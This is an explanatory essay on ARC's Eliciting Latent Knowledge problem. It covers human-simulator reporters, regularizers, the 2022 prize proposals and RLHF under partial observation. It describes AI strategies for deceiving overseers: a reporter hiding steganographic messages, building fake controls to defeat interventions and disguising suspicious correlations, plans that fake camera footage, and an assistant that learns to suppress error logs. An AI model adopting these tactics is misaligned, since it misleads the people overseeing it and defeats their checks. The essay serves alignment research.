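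An unrestricted critic also exploited the judge, though. In early trials, it won almost every case because its very long critiques persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They acknowledge that the limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Labels from such debates would help a reporter only as far as debate brought the judge's verdict closer to the truth.

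### The cost of an explanation

Suppose the assistants are perfect after all. They teach the operator about transistors, she stages attacks that exploit transistors, and she labels the results correctly. A reporter limited to the old human concepts gets these cases wrong, so training on the labels penalizes it.

Christiano and colleagues reply that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science. The predictor acquired its concepts because they improved its forecasts, whether or not anybody could understand them, while people and their assistants learn by steps they can follow. There is therefore no reason to expect the two processes to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might be much easier to train than a model that could also explain why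 a given protein folds as it does.

If so, a reporter could answer as well as possible using only the most advanced concepts people had time to learn. All its training answers would be right, as far as anyone could tell. It would still miss an attack that depended on something the predictor had learned but the assistants had not managed to explain.

Kenton and colleagues found a small sign of such a gap in a side experiment, where they used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model thus learned to recognise the truth more easily than to convey it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback noisy, so the result may reflect that judge more than explanation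 in general. The difficulty also arose in mathematics, where the concepts are already human ones.

#### Why the budget matters

The reply depends on a limit that Christiano and colleagues place on any solution. They start from an "unaligned benchmark", the system developers would build if they cared only about performance. A solution to ELK has to produce a model that does the benchmark's task about as well and as fast, and also answers questions honestly. Training this model must take only a little more computation than training the benchmark, and ideally the extra computation should grow more slowly than the benchmark does.

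This competitiveness requirement comes from a worry about incentives. If the honest system cost a hundred times as much, somebody would probably build the cheaper one. Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic reason for taking that risk, even if incomprehensible models turn out to be extremely useful.

The reply becomes weaker with more computation. If the owner of the SmartVault could get as much explanation as people needed, they might eventually learn every concept the predictor uses, and their labels would then be right wherever the predictor was. A simulator of those people would give the same answers as the translator, so it would no longer matter which one training had produced. The owner might not need a reporter, since people who understood that much could judge the vault's plans directly.

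The remaining argument is mainly about cost. A developer who skips the explanations still gets a more capable system for the same money, and one who includes them has to pay for them again whenever a larger predictor is built. Moderate extra spending would be enough only if explaining cost only moderately more than predicting, and nobody has measured the ratio. Christiano and colleagues call the gap plausible but do not claim to have shown that it exists. They would accept an argument that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, but they don't see how to make one.

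### Adopting the best model that search can find

The idea of imitative generalization is that if gradient descent is good at finding useful concepts, perhaps people should use it to find concepts for themselves. The motive, according to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, is that overseers need access to everything the model knows, because otherwise they may approve plans that look good but have serious bad consequences.

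The method searches over possible changes to a person's picture of the world. A change might be a new fact about transistors or a whole theory of how they fail. Because a person can't try out millions of changes, a trained model predicts how she would forecast the videos after adopting each one. Let Δ be a change and *vᵢ* the *i*-th video in the training data. The search looks for the Δ that maximises

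Σ log P(*vᵢ* | person who has adopted Δ) + log P_human(Δ)

The sum rewards changes that would make the person's forecasts more accurate. The last term penalises changes she would initially have thought improbable, to keep the search from favouring an absurd theory just because it fits the data. Christiano and colleagues include AI assistants here too, because the best change may be too large for one person to take in.

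The person then uses her new understanding to operate the vault and label the results. The search can use as much computation as training the predictor would have taken, so she may learn things that ordinary science could not have found with the same amount of computation. A reporter limited to concepts from ordinary science would get some of her labels wrong.

This works only if the change leaves her old concepts in place. She needs to learn how transistors behave and still know what "diamond" and "robber" mean. But the search selects for good forecasts, and the model that forecasts best may not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers. It might omit them, or use the same words for something else, which would be worse if she didn't notice. With such an ontology mismatch, she could forecast the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

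Her new model then doesn't help her label the hard cases. She can label them using whatever she understands in human terms, but those labels again allow a reporter that uses only the best human-understandable concepts. Christiano and colleagues still call this reporter a human simulator, although the human it simulates is much better informed than the original labeller.

#### How likely a mismatch is

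The easiest mismatches to picture come from physics. People think in terms of solid objects, while an AI might model the world in terms of atoms. It might also use vibrating strings where human physicists use the standard model. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful but unlikely. They also consider physics an unusually favourable case, because people could probably work out how the new structures give rise to the old ones. An AI might also predict long-term social trends from principles that don't involve what any individual believes or wants. It could presumably still predict what individuals say, which is the ability a human simulator needs.

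They worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's way of representing things is not recognisably more or less detailed than ours and may not consist of anything we would call concepts. Such a case is inherently hard to describe, and their best illustration is that researchers can make sense of some of the computation inside large language models but not much of the rest. That could reflect a deep mismatch, but they acknowledge that it could also reflect ordinary concepts stored in an inconvenient form. Ontology mismatch is therefore a strong objection to a method that has to work in every possible case, but a much weaker reason to expect failure in any particular network. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether finding the human concepts in a model that reasons by probabilistic inference would be 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

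Christiano and colleagues also see a way forward. People already have the predictor's model and can watch it run, so they don't have to discover it through science. They compare this to aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe, a computer to run it, and a program that turns it into video. Discovering the simulation's rules from the inside might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in the running code might take only a few, and the right correspondence might be obvious once we had found it.

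Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that would let a team with plenty of time recognise the correct translation of any model, but they don't have one. More computation wouldn't provide one, because a team that only searched for a translation that fitted its own labels could still find a human simulator. They conclude that better data is not enough without help from the inductive bias or a regularizer.

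### Describing the evaluator

A different approach keeps the faulty labels and tells the model about their faults. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a short description of the evaluator to each training example, so the model can learn how its answers should depend on who is judging them. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training examples. Ideally, the model will then use what it knows to satisfy this evaluator.

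The method is meant for systematic errors. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels sometimes corrects the weaker model's mistakes on its own. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is harder to remove because it is a simple rule that is often rewarded.

In one experiment on political even-handedness, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from four editorial perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. They trained it in three ways: with no labels, with labels naming the correct perspective, and with randomly shuffled labels. They then prompted the resulting models with "unbiased", a label that had not appeared in training, and gave them 1,350 new pairs of requests, each pair approaching one topic from opposite sides. Another Claude model graded whether the two responses to each pair were even-handed.

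The model trained with correct labels was even-handed on 64.8 per cent of the pairs, compared with 49.8 per cent for the unlabelled model and 49.4 per cent for the one with shuffled labels. The improvement therefore came from the meaning of the labels and not just the extra text. The original Llama model, before any of this training, scored 82.0 per cent, although it refused requests much more often. Correct labels thus prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased data. The grader and the writer of the training data were models from the same family, which could have affected the scores.

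The other experiment rewarded sycophancy directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. When the user was wrong, the reward was 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing. The value of *s* represented the evaluator's suggestibility and varied from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The label gave *s* as a percentage of its maximum. In the test the label was 0 per cent, meaning an evaluator who gives no credit for false agreement.

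| Model | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Before training, the two figures add up to 100 per cent, as they would for a model that approved every answer. The last row averages nine runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of them and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

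The unlabelled model hardly changed because correcting a mistaken user and agreeing with him earned the same reward on average. The value of *s* averaged 1 in training, and the model couldn't see when it was higher or lower. A model with the label can earn more reward by correcting the user when *s* is below 1 and agreeing with him when it is above 1.

#### Would a simulator of a better evaluator pass?

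In the arithmetic experiment, a model that predicted what the described evaluator would reward, and answered accordingly, would do as well as possible in training and also give true answers when the label was 0 per cent. In half of the training range, honesty already earned more reward than false agreement. The test therefore required the model to extend a pattern it had seen, on sums it could presumably do. It didn't include a fact that every evaluator in training had missed.

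The SmartVault includes such facts. Suppose trainers label their data with descriptions such as "a tired observer" and "a careful operator with AI assistants", and then ask the reporter to satisfy an ideal evaluator. Two readings of "ideal evaluator" fit every training example. If the reporter interprets the phrase as someone who knows what the predictor knows, it will use *z* to report the transistor attack, as the translator would. It might instead extrapolate from the training descriptions to a person who is more careful and better read but still has human concepts, and that person would see an untouched diamond.

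*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses a similar worry, that a model may interpret the labels in terms of the real evaluators behind them and disregard a description of an evaluator who couldn't exist. It argues, with some uncertainty, that the model will probably take the description seriously to some extent, because the labels helped it predict during training how its answers would score. It also responds to the objection that the descriptions will themselves be inaccurate, arguing that describing how we give feedback is easier than giving feedback that reflects what we want. This response is persuasive for known faults such as suggestibility, but less so for the errors that matter most in ELK, because trainers who don't know that a certain attack fools them can't mention it in the label.

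An experiment could test the two readings against each other. The same thing would have to fool every evaluator in training, including the strictest, and the model would have to know about it. The experimenters would then describe to the model an evaluator who wasn't fooled and see whether its answer changed.

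## Whether simplicity, speed or consistency favours the truthful reporter

When both reporters match every label, trainers can still choose between them by how they compute their answers. To do this, they add a regularizer to the loss and minimise

L(R) + λ · penalty(R)

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. If L(T) = L(H) = 0, the reporter with the smaller penalty wins, however small λ is. The trainers therefore need a measurable property that the human simulator always has more of than the direct translator.

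Christiano and colleagues try five such penalties. Each gives the translator an advantage in some cases, but for each they can also describe cases in which the simulator does better.

### Complexity

The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works and a method of inference, while the translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. A penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, might therefore favour the translator. Trainers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question. A translator that only reports whether the diamond is in the room needs very few concepts, but a simulator still needs the whole human model to answer the same question.

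The simulator's size depends only on the people it simulates, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. Suppose the predictor represents a room in terms of physical fields, and someone asks how many people are in it. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid bodies and finally people. Each extra layer makes the translator longer but leaves the simulator unchanged. Physics has a finite number of layers, but Christiano and colleagues think translating the internal states of existing networks may already be complicated.

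#### The Game of Life

They make the argument more precise using the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. All other cells are dead at the next step.

In the example, this grid is the whole physical world, and the predictor knows its rules. The predictor's latent state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, 1,000 cells on a side, and explain the changing totals in terms of objects. An object of type A, for instance, has size 4 and stays still, while one of type D has size 5 and moves diagonally. Objects that collide become "active", and an active region emits a new D on 2 per cent of steps.

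Suppose someone asks how likely it is that there will be a D at a certain place and time. The translator has stored the exact arrangement of cells that makes up a D, and it adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain that arrangement at that place and time. The simulator instead works out what totals a person would see in each history, runs the person's inference on those totals, and averages the results, weighted by the predictor's probabilities.

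Most of the translator's length comes from the stored arrangements, which grow in proportion to the number of cells, *n*. Most of the simulator's length comes from the rules for how objects behave, such as how fast a D moves. These rules grow more slowly, because even an object made of a million cells can simply move diagonally. Suppose the translator takes *n* bits to describe and the simulator takes 1,000 + 10√*n*.

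| Cells in the patterns | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,100 | Translator |
| 1,370 | 1,370 | 1,370 | Tie |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | Simulator |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | Simulator |

The figures are invented, but the simulator will eventually be shorter whenever its length grows more slowly than *n*.

The translator might be simpler if it didn't have to store the patterns cell by cell. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter could store a few facts about a concept and search the predictor for something that fits them. For instance, it might store that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, then look for an arrangement of quarks that matches. It is hard to state the requirements in a way that excludes the simulator, because the simulator's answers about diamonds also agree with what people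 believe about them.

### Computation time

The simulator has to do inference in the human model to answer even one simple question, while the translator may be able to look up the answer. This suggests penalising the time a reporter takes.

Here too, the size of the predictor can cancel the translator's advantage. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and the translator has to process many of them, the running time adds up even if each operation is fast. In the Game of Life, the translator has to check every cell in a pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, so the simulator's work grows more slowly than the translator's.

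But the translator also has an advantage that might grow as the predictor gets larger. The predictor has already done a lot of inference, which the translator can reuse, while the simulator has to do its own. How much computation this saves depends on the training questions. If a person could easily work out the answers from the footage, a simulator can too, and the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the predictor's size.

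Making the questions harder only helps if the translator can still answer them. An encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both reporters. Trainers would need questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from what the predictor has computed. They would also have to ensure that the simulator had no easier way to save time than translating. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a data set, and they regard this counterexample as much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

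They would also be satisfied if the fastest reporter used translation as only one of several tricks, because trainers might then be able to extract the translation and discard the rest. They thought it plausible, but less than 50 per cent likely, that better regularizers would usually force a bad reporter to contain a translator in this way.

### Dependence on late variables

In the screen theft, the translator could answer as soon as the predictor had worked out what the thief would do, while the simulator needed the finished forecast of the video. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the parts of the predictor it reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the work without penalty.

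In the counterexample, the predictor can forecast what people will believe about a theft before it can forecast whether the theft will happen. A thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show an untouched diamond. He is very good at this, and will take the diamond only if he can do so without leaving any clue. After the tampering, it is still unclear whether he will take the diamond, but already clear that nobody will think he has.

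A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be there or people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, a penalty on computation time favours a reporter that uses it. That reporter might translate correctly in many other cases and still fail to report a theft that people wouldn't notice.

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed penalising reporters for reading more activations, the values that a network computes internally. The Alignment Research Center replied that determining what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true. Restricting the reporter to a fixed set of activations has a different problem. A predictor might store facts in a list in whatever order it computes them, so the fact about the diamond would have no fixed place.

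### Working with many predictors

A translator works only with predictors that represent the world in a particular way. It might check for a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. In a different predictor, those nodes would probably mean something else, and the translator's answers would be gibberish. A simulator reads only the nodes that represent the video, so it would give sensible-looking answers with any predictor that represents video in the same way.

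Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest increasing the complexity penalty by the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. They choose the logarithm because a reporter that works with few predictors already contains a lot of information about the predictor it came from, so its parameters help to specify both models.

As an example, suppose every string of 1,000 bits describes a possible predictor. The translator takes 600 bits to describe and works with 2³⁰⁰ of them. The simulator takes 200 bits and works with 2⁹⁰⁰. Using logarithms to base 2, the total penalties are

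T: 600 + 300 = 900

H: 200 + 900 = 1,100

The translator wins even though its own description is three times as long.

The predictors can't be counted one by one, so Christiano and colleagues propose training an alternative predictor to be as simple as possible while staying compatible with the reporter, then comparing its complexity with the real predictor's. If the alternative is much simpler, the reporter constrains the predictor very little.

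A simulator can cheat by storing a description of the predictor it belongs with. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor and answers with nonsense if that part is wrong. It then works with only one predictor, so the logarithm is zero. In the example, its penalty would be 1,200 (200 for its own length plus 1,000 for the description), which is still higher than the translator's. But if the predictor took only 300 bits to describe, the simulator's penalty would be 500, which is less than the translator's length alone.

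A predictor can be enormous and still have a short description. The Game of Life applies a few rules to any number of cells, and low-level physics may be similar. A single predictor of this kind could make the penalties on complexity, computation time and compatibility with many predictors all fail.

### Inconsistency across cases

People could also compare a reporter's answers about two nearly identical plans in which the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it may be reporting what people can detect.

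Statistical patterns can reveal a simulator too. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. The vault stops him in 1 per cent of cases, and in another 1 per cent it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond looks safe about 2 per cent of the time.

Some plans have an innocent-looking property X. For example, they might repeatedly access one location in memory, which corrupts nearby locations and eventually the camera's output. The predictor models this effect and gives tampering a probability of 49 per cent when X is present. It still gives real protection 1 per cent, so the diamond looks safe about 50 per cent of the time. People can notice X but don't know why it matters, so they still give tampering a probability of 1 per cent and a safe-looking diamond 2 per cent.

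The simulator combines the predictor's forecasts of the footage with a human interpretation of it. When the diamond looks safe, a person thinks tampering and real protection are about equally likely. The diamond looks safe in half the cases, so the simulator gives each explanation a probability of about 50% × 50% = 25%.

The same method gives the probability that both happen. Before seeing the footage, the person gives both together a probability of 1% × 1% = 0.01%, assuming they are independent, and gives a safe-looking diamond a probability of 1.99%. When she sees a safe-looking diamond, her probability for both is therefore 0.01 / 1.99, or about 0.5%. She sees one in only half the cases, so the simulator's overall probability for both is about 0.25%.

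Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 per cent for this last figure. Their footnote multiplies by the 50 per cent chance that the diamond looks safe to get the two 25 per cent figures, but omits that step for the probability of both.

| Reporter | Tampering | Real protection | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.25% |
| Translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |

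The correction strengthens their argument. According to the simulator, tampering and real protection occur together 25 times less often than they would if they were independent. With the printed figure, it would be only about 12 times. In general, if people consider the two causes independent beforehand,

P(both) / [P(tampering) × P(protection)] = P_human(looks safe | X) / P_predictor(looks safe | X)

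where the probabilities on the left are the simulator's. Here the ratio is about 2% / 50%, or 1/25. If people expected the diamond to look safe more often than the predictor did, the ratio would be greater than 1 and the correlation would be positive. Trainers would therefore first have to find out in which direction people were wrong, and then penalise the corresponding correlation.

The two causes might not be independent. For example, if the vault only has the resources for one of them, the translator would also report a negative correlation. Christiano and colleagues say that the simulator's correlation would still be more negative whenever people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe.

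#### Whether a simulator could hide the pattern

A simulator's answers might be hard to keep consistent because it produces each one without information about which others the trainers will compare it with. Suspects questioned in separate rooms face a similar problem if they have to invent a story that will stand up to any question. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory that someone with limited computing power can verify many more claims by questioning several provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. Telling the truth might therefore be the easiest way to remain consistent.

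"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" nevertheless describes a way for the reporter to cheat. The reporter starts with the simulator's answers, looks for properties that would be suspiciously correlated, and adjusts the answers to push those correlations in the opposite direction. If it overdid this, it could even look more consistent than the translator.

To determine which way to push, the reporter needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor on many cases would provide this, but might take more computation than translation. A smaller model might be good enough. If the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the human model, a model only twice as large as the human one could find many human errors with very little computation.

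Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat consistency checks. Otherwise, these checks alone would determine the truth, but we normally also need some preference for simple explanations to choose among consistent stories. They describe their argument as "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage in computation time.

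### When the predictor already models people

The simplicity argument assumes that the simulator must contain its own model of human reasoning. A predictor that forecasts what people do and say already has one. If the simulator can use that model, it needs little more than instructions for applying it to the footage. For example, if 150 of the simulator's 200 bits describe human reasoning, reusing the predictor's model could shorten the simulator to about 50 bits.

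This is called weight-sharing because the two models use some of the same parameters, or weights. Christiano and colleagues consider it almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. Weight-sharing means the complexity penalty might favour the simulator even when the translator is fairly simple.

The trainers could try to stop the reporter from using the predictor's model of people. But the reporter could then learn its own model, and the resulting simulator might still be simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on this kind of simulator because they expect it to be harder to exclude. It can also arise even if the predictor has no model of people.

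With weight-sharing, both reporters help equally to describe the part of the predictor that covers human psychology, because both specify how people answer questions. That part does keep the predictor from being very simple, and a simulator that stores a description of its predictor has an advantage only if the description is short. But the shared help leaves the simulator simpler than the translator, which has to make up the difference by helping to describe the rest of the predictor.

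### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples the center had already listed. The center then found new counterexamples to the winning proposals, so none of them was a solution.

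The most common winning idea was to train a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI. For instance, the second AI might have to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter would get a reward if its answers helped. Direct translation seems to convey a lot of information in a convenient form. A reporter that used the predictor's state as a random seed would also convey information, but a second AI with limited computing power might not be able to extract it.

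The reporter could instead hide messages in its wording, which is called steganography. Trainers could prevent the simplest versions by allowing only a few possible answers and checking them for consistency. But the reporter could still encode a message in its answers about things people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Trainers could exclude questions about the moon, but they couldn't exclude questions about tampering, and people are often unsure of those answers too. The reporter's answers about tampering might then depend on the message it needed to send.

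Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter should be continuous, meaning that its answers should change only a little when the world changes a little. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might put up a screen in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, he does it between two frames of the video, and people no longer notice. The translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe.

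To penalise that jump, trainers need to measure how much the world has changed. They could compare the predictor's activations, but similar activations don't always represent similar worlds. If a predictor describes the world in sentences, adding "not" barely alters the text but greatly changes the world it describes. The translator's answers would then have to jump, while a simulator's might change more smoothly.

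Abram Demski's winning proposal used causal interventions. The trainers choose a question and a different answer to it, for example that the thief never entered. They make the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to give that answer. They then rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation and ask the reporter other questions, and people judge whether its answers make sense together. If the reporter is a translator, the change should alter what the predictor represents about the thief, and the consequences should follow when the computation is rerun.

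This is easiest if each answer depends on a small, fixed part of the predictor, which isn't always the case. Otherwise, a bad reporter can create a fake control. It monitors one part of the predictor and acts as an ordinary simulator as long as that part looks normal. If someone has changed that part, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of a hypothetical situation and answers as a person imagining that situation would. The search for the smallest change selects the fake control because altering it takes a smaller change than altering what the predictor represents about the thief. The answers then all seem plausible, even though the predictor's representation of the theft hasn't changed.

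Another group of winners proposed training reporters for a series of gradually more powerful predictors. Translation might be easiest for the first predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system which becomes honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that develops a new way of modelling the world. Even if the new method contributes little at first, the translator has to learn to translate all of it, and adding a simulator for that part may be easier.

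### What the counterexamples establish

| Penalty | Simulator's disadvantage | Condition under which it can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Needs a full model of human reasoning | Translation takes even longer to describe |
| Computation time | Has to do human inference for each answer | The training questions make that inference cheap |
| Late variables | Needs the forecast video | The predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true |
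| Many predictors | Works with any predictor that represents video the same way | The predictor has a short description, which the simulator can store |
| Inconsistency | Produces strange correlations across cases | A cheap method can disguise them |

Like the Bayes-net example, these counterexamples rule out a guarantee but don't show that failure is likely. Training could favour the translator in almost every network people build and still fail ARC's test.

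Christiano and colleagues use such a strict test because they worry that a method suited to human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, before researchers have time to replace it. They also find it easier to make progress on simple imaginary cases, since they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. But the test can't rank two strategies that both fail, even if one would fail far more often.

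The counterexamples also differ in strength. The Game of Life example includes pseudocode and explicitly compares the reporters' complexity, but it still assumes how that complexity grows. For computation time and consistency, Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that a better data set or better checks would favour the translator. They first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss that favoured the translator, but by the end of their report they believed several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the problem.

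Christiano and colleagues' advice for someone who had to use a powerful AI at short notice is less strict than their research method. They would train many reporters with different data and combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter described tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails on new cases has probably learned something like human simulation, so even a single report of tampering that a person would have missed deserves attention. This reasoning fails if trainers reward reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with each other. They thought this approach might plausibly work in practice when the main obstacle was an ontology mismatch, but expected it to fail for large models that had learned to carry out their own searches or training internally.

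#### The odds in 2021 and what followed

In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the outlook. ARC's prize soon produced some new ideas and counterexamples, but most proposals followed approaches ARC had already considered.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers should be consistent because they reflect relationships that already exist inside the predictor, whereas a simulator's should be consistent largely because it searches for stories that people would find coherent. If researchers could trace these reasons, they could penalise consistency that comes from such a search, but Christiano and colleagues could not yet say exactly what a reason was.

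The Alignment Research Center (ARC) went on to pursue explanations of this kind, including for mechanistic anomaly detection, the detection of outputs that a model produces in an unusual way. ARC now describes its work as research on formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour. These explanations would show how a network's internal computation produces its results, so researchers could predict its behaviour in new situations without running it.

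In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced his return as executive director and gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks neural networks very likely have good explanations. He is less confident that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network to do what needs explaining, and puts this at "less than 50-50".

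The 50 per cent figure was about whether a worst-case solution exists, and the 10 per cent figure is about whether one organisation can complete a broader programme in time, so the drop doesn't measure a loss of confidence in ELK. But nearly five years later, ARC is still looking for a general way to produce the explanations, and Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

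*Returning to ARC* also estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. These methods include much more than the five penalties, and Christiano warns that developers could still apply them badly. But his estimate implies that methods with no worst-case guarantee can probably keep working until then.

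## How a reporter that repeats human judgement steers the choice of plans

The SmartVault's owner uses the reporter's answers to choose between plans. Suppose the search procedure queries the reporter about whether the diamond will still be there after each candidate plan, and carries out a plan that gets a "yes". A human simulator answers "yes" both to a plan that protects the diamond and to one that convincingly fakes the camera picture, so the search can't use its answers to tell the two apart. Whether the diamond is still there afterwards then depends on how many plans of each kind the search finds.

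### A million plans

In an invented example, the search covers a million plans. Of these, 100 protect the diamond, 900 tamper with the camera in a way no person could detect, and the other 999,000 visibly fail. The predictor forecasts the outcome of every plan correctly, and the search picks at random among the plans that get a "yes" from the reporter.

With the direct translator, only the 100 protective plans pass, so the diamond is safe. With the human simulator, 1,000 plans pass and 900 of them tamper, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that the diamond is safe. The owner would have done just as well judging the footage herself.

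Discarding the visible failures raises the share of plans that tamper undetectably from 0.09 per cent of the full million to 90 per cent of those that remain, even though nothing in the search aims to deceive anyone. The share of protective plans rises by the same factor of a thousand, from 0.01 to 10 per cent. If no plan protected the diamond, the simulator would still pass the 900 that tamper undetectably, whereas the translator would reject the whole million and the owner would learn that she needed a better vault.

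With *g* protective plans, *b* tampering plans and a judge who catches a fraction *c* of the tampering, the chance that the chosen plan protects the diamond is

*g* / (*g* + *b*(1 − *c*))

Searching more plans makes no difference if the mix of protective and tampering plans stays the same. If a search of ten million plans finds 1,000 protective and 9,000 tampering ones, the protective share is still 10 per cent. But if tampering plans turn up faster, and the wider search finds 400 protective and 19,600 tampering ones, that share falls to 2 per cent.

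| Reporter and circumstances | Protective plans that pass | Tampering plans that pass | Chance the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Simulator | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Simulator, judge catches half the tampering | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| Simulator, judge catches 90% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| Simulator, judge catches 99% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| Simulator, wider search | 400 | 19,600 | 2% |
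| Simulator, wider search, judge catches 90% | 400 | 1,960 | 17% |

If a judge catches nine in ten tampering plans, the diamond's chance of being safe is still little better than even, and the wider search removes most of the improvement she makes. In the original example, she would have to catch all but one of the 900 tampering plans to give the diamond a 99 per cent chance of being safe.

People disagree about how the mix would change in practice. In the comments on ARC's announcement of its report, one commenter argued that because the diamond starts out in the vault, an AI might have little reason to find one of the few ways to fake the picture. The reply was that as tasks become more sophisticated, real goals get harder to achieve while tampering stays about equally difficult. Even guarding a diamond gets harder as thieves improve. The commenter agreed that hard-to-reach goals are more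 typical of real uses, so the vault may be a relatively favourable case.

Picking at random among the plans that pass also makes the simulator look better than it is. A real defence may leave signs of a struggle on the footage, while a fake can be as reassuring as the vault's AI can make it. If a person would be 99 per cent sure after watching the best real defence and 99.9 per cent sure after the best fake, a search that maximises her confidence will always pick the fake.

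In Christiano and colleagues' example of strange correlations, the simulator overrates plans with the innocent-looking property X. It gives them a 25 per cent chance of really protecting the diamond, when the true chance is 1 per cent. A search guided by the simulator would therefore favour these plans, although they protect the diamond no better than other plans and tamper 49 times as often.

### When training does the selecting

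Training can also select for appearances. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, trainers fit a reward function to those comparisons, and the model learns to earn a high reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when people see only part of what the model did.

Let *s* be a course of events, G(*s*) its true value to the person judging it, and O(*s*) what she sees of it. She forms a belief B(*s′* | O(*s*)) about what is really going on, and values what she sees at

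G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | O(*s*)) · G(*s′*)

where the sum runs over the possible courses of events *s′*. Any two that look the same to her get the same G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the policies RLHF rates best are those with the highest average G_obs. (A policy is a model's rule for choosing actions.) Their proof assumes that she generally prefers whatever she expects to be better, with some random noise, which they consider an optimistic picture of real people.

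They also compare a policy that RLHF wrongly rates best with a truly best policy that RLHF underrates. Relative to the truly best policy, the first always shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the person overestimates the policy more, on average, and it looks better overall. In overjustification, the policy gives up real value so that the person underestimates it less. Replacing a vault's strongest defence with a weaker one because the weaker one shows up on camera would be overjustification.

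In one example, an assistant types commands to install graphics software, and the person sees only the log. The assistant can add an instruction to keep error messages out of the log. If the installation then fails, the log looks as it would if the assistant had never tried. A person who thinks a hidden failure is unlikely prefers this log to one with an error message, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. In experiments with simulated people, training led the assistant to start hiding errors at the level of trust the theory predicted.

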